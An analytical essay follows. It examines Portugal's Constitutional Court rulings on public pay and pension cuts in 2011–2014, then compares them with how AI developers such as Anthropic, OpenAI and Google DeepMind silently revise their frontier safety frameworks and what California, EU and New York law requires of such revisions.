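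Most of the cases arose from a loan. In February 2011 the interest rate on Portuguese government bonds passed 7 per cent (Violante 2021, *Constitutional Adjudication as a Forum for Contesting Austerity*). Parliament rejected a new austerity package, the government resigned, and in April the outgoing ministers asked for help. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend €78 billion between 2011 and 2014, in instalments that depended on regular reviews of Portugal's progress.

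The Court could review the cuts without a lawsuit from workers or pensioners. The President of the Republic could send a bill to the Court before signing it. Once a law was in force, the President, the Ombudsman or a tenth of the members of parliament (23 of 230) could challenge it.

### Losing two payments out of fourteen

The first pay cuts began in 2011, before the loan. They reduced public salaries above €1,500 a month by 3.5 to 10 per cent, or 5 per cent on average. The Court upheld them in Ruling 396/2011, finding that the constitution protects a worker's right to be paid but not a right to a particular amount. The cuts would probably last for several years, but the Court considered them temporary because they responded to an exceptional situation. It declined to decide whether a tax rise would have worked as well, and held that people paid from public funds could bear an extra sacrifice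 "within certain limits".

The 2012 budget went much further. Portuguese employees and pensioners normally receive fourteen monthly payments a year, including one for the summer holiday and one for Christmas. The budget suspended both extra payments for public workers and pensioners who received more than €1,100 a month, and reduced them for those who received €600 to €1,100. For someone in that range with monthly pay of M euros, each extra payment fell to 1,320 − 1.2M euros, so the cut rose from nothing at €600 to the whole payment at €1,100.

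In 2013 the government suspended only the holiday payment, using the same formula for workers. Before tax, the two measures cost them:

| Monthly pay | Normal yearly pay | Loss in 2012 (two payments) | Loss in 2013 (one payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 | €8,400 | €0 | €0 |
| €800 | €11,200 | €880 (7.9%) | €440 (3.9%) |
| €1,000 | €14,000 | €1,760 (12.6%) | €880 (6.3%) |
| €1,500 | €21,000 | €3,000 (14.3%) | €1,500 (7.1%) |

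People earning more than €1,500 were also subject to the 2011 cut. In 2012, a worker whose pay had already fallen by 5 per cent received twelve payments at 95 per cent, equal to 11.4 of the normal 14, so the combined loss was 18.6 per cent. With one extra payment restored, the loss would have been 11.8 per cent in 2013.

In Ruling 353/2012, the Court struck down the suspension because it breached proportional equality. Ordinary equality requires the state to treat similar cases alike and allows it to treat different cases differently. Proportional equality also requires any difference in treatment to be proportionate to the reason for it.

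The Constitutional Court accepted that cutting public pay reduces a deficit quickly and with certainty, and that this justified some difference in treatment between public and private workers. It then asked whether the size of the difference was manifestly excessive. According to the English extracts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal* (2013), the Constitutional Court considered that the loss reached 14.3 per cent of yearly income, would last three years and came on top of the earlier cuts and a pay freeze. It also considered that most people with other sources of income, however high, made no equivalent sacrifice. The government had argued that public workers earned more on average and had safer jobs, but the Constitutional Court found this unproven and, in any case, insufficient to justify the difference.

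### Striking down a cut but letting it run

The Court announced this ruling on 5 July 2012, halfway through the budget year. The constitution allows it to limit the effects of a ruling for reasons of legal certainty, fairness or an exceptionally important public interest. The Court used this power to let the suspension continue until the end of 2012. The loan depended on a deficit of no more than 4.5 per cent of national output that year, and the Court thought it hardly possible to design other savings in the remaining months. If the lenders stopped paying, the state might become insolvent.

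A public worker on €1,500 a month therefore still lost €3,000, even though the court had ruled in the workers' favour. Latvia's Constitutional Court had faced a similar danger in 2009 and gave the state several years to repay its pensioners. The Portuguese judges could perhaps have ordered something similar, since a debt payable in 2015 would have put less pressure on the state's cash in 2012.

Deferral can also give governments an incentive to pass unconstitutional cuts. If a court always deferred its rulings, a government could put such a cut in each year's budget and keep that year's savings. The Court did not defer its 2013 ruling on holiday pay, so the state had to pay in full. In May 2014 it made another pay ruling apply only from the day of the decision, which left the state with five months of savings. Violante calls the 2012 deferral the only one of its kind, but in an article with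 Canotilho and Lanceiro she treats 2014 as a repeat. In 2012 the state could go on applying a cut that the Court had just struck down, whereas in 2014 it could only keep what it had already saved.

### The budget for 2013

After the 2012 ruling, the government restored the Christmas payment and raised taxes. It reduced the number of income tax bands from eight to five, generally raised the rates, and added a 3.5 per cent surtax on income above the minimum wage. It also suspended public workers' holiday payment and 90 per cent of pensioners' holiday payment, with smaller reductions for people on €600 to €1,100.

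President Aníbal Cavaco Silva, who belonged to the main governing party, challenged the budget, as did the Ombudsman and two groups of opposition members. The ruling, Tribunal Constitucional's *Acórdão n.º 187/2013* (2013), records the President's argument that the suspension was really a tax on public workers. A tax should depend on ability to pay, and job security is a poor measure of that. For example, a famous athlete on a one-year contract may earn more than a civil servant earns in many years.

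The Court decided the case on 5 April 2013. It struck down four of the nine contested measures, according to JURIST's *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013). The Court held that the suspension was not a tax, because the state had acted as an employer, but still found a breach of proportional equality. *O control xudicial das políticas de austeridade* (Aymerich Cano, 2013) sets out the Court's reasons in detail.

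The Court's main reason for rejecting the cuts was the passage of time. In 2011 the government could say that nothing else would work fast enough. By the third budget under the loan programme, it had had time to look for alternatives, and the Court expected it to estimate how much each one would raise or save. The general tax rise did not help the government's case, because public workers paid it too and the gap between them and other taxpayers remained. The Court also rejected the argument that public workers have a special duty to the public interest, because that duty governs how they do their jobs, not how much of the deficit they should cover.

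The Court also struck down the cut to pensions, which took 90 per cent of one of the 14 yearly payments, or 6.4 per cent of yearly income, from pensioners receiving more than €1,100 a month. Most pensioners can no longer change their plans, whereas a worker can in theory look for a better job or emigrate.

The budget also placed a 5 per cent levy on sickness benefit and a 6 per cent levy on unemployment benefit. Someone receiving €500 a month in unemployment benefit would have lost €30. The Court found no right to a particular amount of benefit and accepted that parliament could reduce it. But it held that applying the levies even to people on the legal minimum was disproportionate and could endanger a decent existence. The government brought the levies back in 2014 with an exemption for the lowest benefits. The Court struck them down again, holding that people who were already ill or out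 of work should not bear another loss.

The Court upheld the tax changes, including the surtax. The constitution requires income tax to be progressive and the surtax had a flat rate, but the Court considered the two taxes together and found them still progressive enough. It also upheld the extraordinary solidarity contribution, a temporary charge of 3.5 per cent on pensions between €1,350 and €1,800 and at least 10 per cent on those above €3,750.

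Many commentators had expected the Court to strike down the contribution, and its different treatment of the two measures is not easy to defend. The Court allowed the contribution, which took €400 a month from a pensioner on €4,000, but rejected the holiday cut, which took about €260 a month from the same pensioner, averaged over fourteen payments. It treated the contribution as an emergency payment into the pension system. A better explanation may be that the contribution spared everyone below €1,350, whereas the holiday cut affected pensions from just over €600.

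### Legitimate expectations

The Court's test for legitimate expectations comes down to four questions:

1. Did the state act in a way that led people to expect a rule to continue?
2. Was the expectation reasonable?
3. Did people plan their lives around it?
4. Is there a public interest strong enough to override it?

People win if the answer is yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. The Court had applied this principle in Ruling 399/2010 to an income tax rise that parliament adopted in mid-2010 but that covered the whole year. It upheld the tax because taxpayers could see that taxes were likely to rise, and the state of the public finances outweighed any expectations they still had.

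In 2013, public workers won on equality but lost their argument about legitimate expectations. The Court did not think the suspension of their holiday payment was unforeseeable, because the state had suspended the same payment the year before as part of a multi-year plan. This reasoning is a little uncomfortable, because the Court had declared the earlier suspension unconstitutional. It accepted that its 2012 ruling might have raised workers' hopes, but gave this little weight. If each cut makes the next one easier to foresee, a government can weaken expectations by making repeated cuts.

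Three more rulings in 2013 show when the principle does protect people. Ruling 474/2013 concerned a bill that would have allowed the state to dismiss public employees after a reorganisation or budget cut if it could not find them another post within 12 months. The Court found the grounds for dismissal too vague to amount to the just cause the constitution requires. It also held that staff with tenure could reasonably expect to lose their jobs only through their own fault. The state had strengthened that expectation by citing their job security as a reason for cutting their pay. It therefore needed a strong reason to remove that security, and it had not given one.

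In Ruling 794/2013, the Court upheld an increase in public employees' working week from 35 to 40 hours for the same pay, which reduced their hourly pay by 12.5 per cent. The Court acknowledged that this was in effect a pay cut, but accepted that parliament was bringing public employment closer to private employment and that public offices could stay open longer. It had rejected the loss of holiday pay, a smaller cut of 7.1 per cent, but that cut created a difference between public and private workers, while the longer week reduced one.

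Ruling 862/2013 concerned a bill to bring the pensions of former civil servants into line with the general system. The bill would have permanently cut pensions above €600 by about 10 per cent, including those already being paid. Someone with a pension of €1,000 a month would have lost €1,400 a year. All 13 judges rejected the bill on 19 December 2013, as Agence Europe's *New cut in austerity programme* (2013) reported.

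Ribeiro and Gil (2016), a judge and an adviser, stress in their report for the Court, *Prestaciones sociales y ciudadanía*, that parliament may change pensions and even reduce them. But the bill at issue would have cut the pensions of retired civil servants. The state had fixed these pensions when people retired and had clearly signalled that they would not change. The government argued that the pension scheme was running out of money. The Court replied that contributions were bound to fall short because the state had closed the scheme to new staff in 2006, and that society as a whole should cover the gap. Only a general and well-studied reform could have justified cutting pensions already in payment, and the Court saw this bill as an isolated attempt to save money at once.

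### When "temporary" ran out

In 2014 the government replaced the 2011 pay cuts with cuts of 2.5 to 12 per cent, starting at salaries of €675 a month instead of €1,500. The opposition members who challenged the new cuts argued that the state had repeatedly led people to expect normal pay when the loan programme ended (Tribunal Constitucional, 2014). The Court struck the cuts down on 30 May, in Ruling 413/2014, but on grounds of equality. It said some of the salaries were so low that any reduction would do serious harm.

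Parliament then passed a bill that brought back the 2011 cuts until 2018. The cuts would apply in full for the rest of 2014 and at 80 per cent in 2015, when they would range from 2.8 to 8 per cent. They would shrink further in later years, but the bill did not say by how much. The President asked the Court to review the bill before he signed it.

In Ruling 574/2014, the Court allowed the pay cuts for 2014 and 2015 but rejected them for 2016 to 2018. The full plan would have reduced pay for eight years, from 2011 to 2018. The Court did not think workers could expect full pay as early as 2015, since the recovery was slow. Portugal was also still in the EU's excessive deficit procedure, which applies to countries that borrow too much, and the cut for 2015 was already smaller. The Court did not see the cuts planned after 2015 as a temporary response to an emergency, especially as the bill had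 no fixed timetable for ending them.

The Court had never set a maximum number of years for austerity cuts. It asked whether the exceptional situation still existed and whether the cuts were shrinking. The EU's excessive deficit procedure gave it independent evidence of the emergency, so it did not have to rely only on the government's account.

A smaller permanent cut can be worse than a larger temporary one. The temporary solidarity contribution took 3.5 per cent of a €1,500 pension, or €52.50 a month, and the Court upheld it again for 2014. The government then proposed a permanent replacement at 2 per cent, or €30 a month. In Ruling 575/2014, the Court rejected this because it breached legitimate expectations. Beyond three and a half years, this pensioner would have paid more in total under the permanent charge than in two years of the temporary one.

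### The older rule against social retrogression

The Court could have used a rule much closer to the Covenant's. In Ruling 39/84, it struck down a law that abolished most of the legal basis of the National Health Service. The constitution required the state to create a health service, and the Court held that once the state had done so, this duty became a duty not to abolish the service.

The Court soon narrowed this idea. In Ruling 101/92 it held that social retrogression was forbidden only if it affected acquired rights, and that the real problem then was legal certainty. Ruling 509/2002 concerned a new minimum income benefit for people aged 25 and over, which replaced one open from age 18. The Court reasoned that voters must be able to elect a government with different social policies, so a ban on retrogression could apply only in extreme cases. It struck down the age limit because of what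 young people needed rather than what the previous law had given them. The state had to guarantee them the minimum for a dignified existence and had provided no adequate substitute for the benefit.

Ribeiro and Gil conclude that the Court never fully accepted a ban on social retrogression. A pure ban would assume that a country's resources always grow. The Court upheld charges for using the health service, higher university fees and the end of subsidised housing loans for young people, all of which it could easily have called backward steps.

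People who want more protection for social rights and people who want less have both criticized the Court's reliance on general principles. Almeida Ribeiro, a judge of the Court, objects in *Controlo judicial das restrições aos Direitos Sociais* (2020) that courts avoid social rights by stretching very abstract ideas such as equality and legitimate expectations. He argues that judges could often test a cut to a social right for proportionality, as they do with restrictions on civil liberties. Canotilho and colleagues see two advantages in the Court's approach. Judges who disagreed about social rights could still agree that a burden was unfair, and politicians could not escape the rulings by amending one article of the constitution.

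### How the reasoning compares with the Covenant's conditions

The Court and the Committee ask many of the same questions, but they start from different places.

| | Covenant test | Portuguese Court |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Protection before and after the cut | People who bear the cut and people who do not |
| Starting point | Presumption against the cut | Parliament may cut, within limits |
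| Alternatives | The state must have examined them | Little scrutiny in 2011, estimates expected by 2013 |
| Duration | The crisis, or as long as necessary | As long as an exceptional situation justifies it |
| Minimum protection | Minimum core of each right | Minimum for a dignified existence |
| Participation | A separate factor | Little role |

The most important difference between the two tests is in what they mainly compare. If a government cut every wage, pension and benefit by 5 per cent, a claim based on proportional equality would probably fail, because nobody in the same position would have escaped the cut. Under the Covenant, the state would still have to justify the reduction in social security and protect the poorest people.

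Proportional equality can therefore spread losses to more people. The government responded to the 2012 ruling by raising taxes on everyone, and the Court upheld the increases. This may well have been fairer, since people with high private incomes contributed more. But the 2012 ruling gave private-sector workers no protection against the new taxes.

The Portuguese court's approach to alternatives moved closer to the Covenant test over time. The court gave Parliament the benefit of the doubt in the first year, but by the third it required figures. The Greek Council of State drew a similar distinction between the first emergency cuts and later ones. The Covenant test does not set a stricter standard for later cuts, although a reviewer could take into account how much time the state had when deciding how careful "the most careful consideration" has to be.

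The Court was sometimes stricter than the Covenant's conditions appear to be. It struck down the second version of the levies on sickness and unemployment benefits, even though that version exempted the lowest benefits and so may well have respected the minimum core. The Court was more lenient in other respects. It rejected a claim that the pay cuts violated the right to collective bargaining, and it did not make consultation with workers a general condition for a cut.

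### The opposite result in Strasbourg

Two pensioners who had lost money because of the deferral challenged the 2012 cuts at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Lino Santos Januário had a monthly pension of €910.92 and lost €684.02 from each of his two extra payments, a total of €1,368.04, or 10.7 per cent of his yearly pension. The Strasbourg court put António da Conceição Mateus's loss at €1,102.40, or 10.8 per cent, though the statutory formula gives only about €541 for his monthly pension of €722.87.

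On 8 October 2013 the Strasbourg court unanimously declared both complaints inadmissible. It examined them under the right to property, which covers pensions but does not guarantee a particular amount. States have wide discretion in economic policy, so the court asked only whether these men had borne a disproportionate and excessive burden. They had kept their basic pensions for all twelve months and lost less than 11 per cent, and the law limited the cuts to three years. The court did not find it disproportionate to cut public pay and pensions without equivalent cuts in the private sector. It added that it was not its job to decide whether Portugal had better options.

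The two courts disagreed about how to judge the cuts, but their decisions are legally compatible. A pensioner may be able to bear a loss of 10.7 per cent and still have good reason to complain that a neighbour with the same income lost nothing. An international court also knows less about a country's budget than a national court does, and the Convention sets a minimum that national constitutions may exceed. The international court's decision is therefore weak evidence that the Portuguese judges were wrong about their own constitution, though it is better evidence that a human rights court can find the same cut moderate.

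### The cost, and what the government did next

News reports differ on how much the April 2013 ruling cost the government in lost savings in the 2013 budget. JURIST, citing the BBC, put the figure at approximately €1.5 billion. European Sources Online's *Portugal court rules against austerity* lists a headline from *The Portugal News* of 6 April that gives €1.35 billion, which Violante also reports. The higher figure is probably a looser estimate of the same sum, so the more exact €1.35 billion is the better one to use. Either figure is less than 2 per cent of the €78 billion loan.

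The government mostly looked for the money elsewhere. It renegotiated the loan conditions and proposed the dismissal scheme, the 40-hour week and the pension cut as replacements. The Court then rejected two of the three. The lenders also wrote "legal safeguards" into the loan documents. These encouraged the government to put reforms into general laws that the Court could review before they took effect.

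After the pension ruling of December 2013, the government widened the solidarity contribution to make up for the lost savings (Tribunal Constitucional, 2014). The contribution took 3.5 per cent of pensions between €1,000 and €1,350 a month. The Court upheld the change, so a former private-sector worker with a pension of €1,200 lost €42 a month, partly because the Court had protected former civil servants in its earlier ruling. In 2015 the contribution applied only to pensions above €4,611, according to the legal database Lexploria.

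The May 2014 ruling left a budget gap of €700 million, according to Reuters' *Portugal's supreme court knocks down austerity measures* (2014). Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, put the gap at €500 million and described a new package in July to cover it. Talks with the lenders about replacement measures failed, and the government gave up the last loan instalment to avoid extending the programme.

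### The charge of judicial overreach

Critics accused the Court of taking over decisions that belong to parliament. One of its judges, Pedro Machete, made a version of this argument in his dissent from the April 2013 ruling. He accepted that an emergency does not suspend the constitution, but he thought the danger to the country required judges to be cautious, consider the consequences of rejecting a measure, and give especially strong reasons for doing so. He believed only the cuts were sure to meet the deficit target, because a salary cut saves a known amount while tax revenue depends on the economy.

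Aymerich Cano replies that Machete's preference for spending cuts over taxes was itself ideological, and hard to reconcile with the neutrality he asked of the Court. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the majority. Judges who say that a government could have found the money elsewhere are making an economic judgment, even if they leave the choice of measure to parliament.

Other critics, cited by Violante, called the case law "insular" and "parochial" because the Court treated the cuts as purely Portuguese choices. Portugal suspended the extra payments in 2012 to meet a condition that the lenders had added to the loan agreement. The critics argued that a country that needs the next instalment to pay its bills does not choose its policies freely. The Court answered most directly in Ruling 574/2014, where it said that European law required Portugal to reduce its deficit but did not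 dictate how, so parliament still had to choose means that respected the constitution.

The rulings also had political consequences. Finance minister Vítor Gaspar resigned on 1 July 2013. According to the European University Institute's *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law* (2019), he wrote in his resignation letter that the Court's rulings had undermined his credibility, though he also mentioned his growing isolation in the cabinet.

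The Court's defenders point out that it upheld the first pay cuts, the longer working week, the solidarity contribution and the tax rises. Violante adds that the feared disaster never came. The lenders accepted other measures, and Portugal left the programme in May 2014 without needing another loan. Aymerich Cano notes that the deficit limit for 2013 rose from 3.0 to 4.5 and then to 5.5 per cent of national output, so the targets were less fixed than ministers had suggested. This evidence weakens the claim that there was no alternative to the measures the Court rejected. It does not prove that the rulings did no economic harm, since nobody knows how Portugal would have fared without them, and the lenders may have relaxed the targets because of the recession.

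Violante also uses the democratic argument to defend the court. A government that had already resigned agreed the loan and sidelined parliament, and the state never published an official Portuguese translation of the agreement. She argues that if lenders had already narrowed parliament's choices, judges were protecting self-government by insisting that other options existed. Nogueira de Brito (2016) similarly notes that the case law can be read as an assertion of national sovereignty. *The Portuguese Constitutional Court case law on austerity measures*, a paper on the charge of judicial activism, argues that judges should be "active" rather than "activist" when national laws endanger constitutional rights. An unelected court is still an odd substitute for a weakened parliament, but elected politicians, including a President from the governing party, brought many of the main challenges.

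A more practical objection is that the Court never told parliament how much inequality was too much. It accepted an average pay cut of 5 per cent in 2011 and rejected a combined loss of about 19 per cent in 2012. It then rejected a combined loss of about 12 per cent, before counting the new taxes, and a third design in 2014. A numerical limit in the first ruling might have spared public workers two more years of uncertainty, but it would also have brought the judges much closer to writing the budget.

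## How AI developers revise their safety commitments, and what the law asks of them

Removals from an AI developer's safety framework are harder to see than the budget cuts Portugal's judges reviewed, because developers leave many changes out of their own accounts of a revision. The judges could compare one year's budget with the next and see what each group had lost.

Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, promises to test its models for it, and sets out the safeguards it will have in place if a model has that capability. For example, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to better protect a model against misuse and theft if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some developers also promise to pause if the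 safeguards are not ready in time.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that most such measures were still voluntary.

Many of the developers' safety commitments are too vague to break. A developer that promises to act "as appropriate", for example, can do less the following year without changing the text of its commitment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The benchmark is demanding and the scores measure only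 what companies wrote down, but they help to explain why backward steps can be hard to identify.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They itemised the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, checked examples from both companies against the original documents:

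- xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders try to defeat its safeguards, and published no account of the revision.
- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".
- Google DeepMind's new version also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when it decides whether to release it.

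Removing "2x" took away a figure that outsiders could check and gave Google DeepMind more room to decide what counts as substantial.

### Measuring silent changes

Zhu's study was the first to systematically measure how much developers disclose about their revisions. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy they had published. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across these pairs.

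A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changing "we will" to "we may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Suppose a developer used to promise external tests and now only permits them. If the developer writes in its changelog that external testing is now optional, the change is announced. If it writes only that it has updated its approach to external testing, the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention testing there, the change is silent. Zhu's strict measure treats partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient measure does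 not.

Developers gave an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, 64 per cent counted as silent on the strict measure and 30 per cent on the lenient one. So for roughly a third of the changes, the developer identified the area affected but did not say what had changed in it.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
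|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
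| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which explained none of its revisions. If its 88 material changes were counted as silent, the overall figures would rise to 71 and 43 per cent.

Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those all counted as gains, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because the study gives every commitment the same weight, whether it is a promise to pause training or a promise to update a web page.

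On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

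The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat rounds, and Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. Agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Anthropic makes all of these models, and its revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

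The figures also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the silent share fell to 49 per cent on the strict measure and 20 per cent on the lenient one, so the exact figure of 64 per cent is uncertain. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is firmer, because the share in the sample was 77 and 78 per cent with the two other models, compared with Zhu's 85 per cent.

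### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-known weakening was made openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 still made a similar promise. If a model needed the higher security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company would pause training any model at least as capable. If no temporary protection was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it.

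This commitment already had an exception in a footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the exception became the general approach. The company separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and stated that it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

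- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case of this kind. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

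A model is "highly capable" if it could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has such a model and poor safeguards, the situation that worried Anthropic most. Both promises also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safety work, which those companies may keep secret.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement. It said its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which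 found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy itself gives a further reason, which amounts to a claim that the change was necessary. If one developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It was preparing for a situation it considered likely, whereas Portugal's government was already short of money when it made its cuts.

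Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Its announcement includes no estimate of how much risk the new version might add.

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review some of the reports. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic undertook to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it was failing to meet them. This resembles a mild rule against going backwards, but it is a weak commitment because it only requires the company to try.

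Anthropic was open about the main change in its announcement, but the revision contained many others. Zhu found that, by the strict measure, 58 of its 86 material changes were silent, although Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest in the study. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

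Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced staff access to the complete reports. All staff with regular clearance could previously read them, but the policy now requires Anthropic to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report.

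### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had added its own exception for rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses the possibility that another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that this could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its requirements in that area, on three conditions:

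- It judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove this.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival's score 40. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 41, so its minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. The first condition might rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI makes that judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out. Stelling and colleagues see a wider danger that several developers who measure their risk against one another could all lower their standards together over time.

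The clause also shows why people can disagree about what counts as an announcement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the new version, stated plainly that the company might "adjust our requirements". The changelog less directly described a clarified focus on marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what already exists) and an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system. Zhu counted the change as announced.

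OpenAI also added a footnote that it did not list in the changelog. It says that a smaller model made from a model below the danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI used to promise to keep enabling external research and government access. The new version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covers this change.

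OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from an internal advisory group whose members the leadership appoints. The board can reverse decisions. At Anthropic, the board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so someone outside management has to consider it in advance.

OpenAI is changing its framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two danger levels, for cybersecurity.

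In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, and the post still linked to the April 2025 version. If OpenAI had not finished the update by then, it missed its own expectation but did not break a promise, because it had written "we expect to", which Zhu ranks as a weaker commitment than "we will".

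### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. As Zhu describes it, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material modification". Zhu's definition is narrower because it applies to individual commitments, while the Act applies to the whole framework. A developer could therefore argue that a change to one commitment is too small to need a justification.

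In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least once a year. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog that explains how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act is similar in design to California's law, so it will probably also require developers to explain material revisions.

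These rules require developers to give reasons for changes, but none of them appears to contain a presumption against weaker commitments. The Californian rule is closest to a duty to publish an explanation, after which the developer may make the change, and it applies equally whether the developer strengthens or weakens its framework. Neither the Californian nor the European rule, as Zhu sets them out, requires a developer to show that it examined milder alternatives, consulted anyone or set an end date. It is also unclear who could judge whether the reasons are good enough.

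California's rule also differs from the Covenant test in its timing. It lets a developer justify a change up to 30 days afterwards, so the developer could write the justification after making the decision. The Committee wants careful consideration beforehand, and Latvia's pension law failed largely because nobody had done that work in time. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline than California's, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

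The European rules come closer to the Covenant in setting a minimum. According to Stelling and colleagues, a signatory's framework has to meet specified criteria for managing risk. A developer that removed something the Code requires could therefore be in breach however good its reasons were, much as a state may not cut below the minimum core. For changes above that minimum, the developer only has to explain the change.

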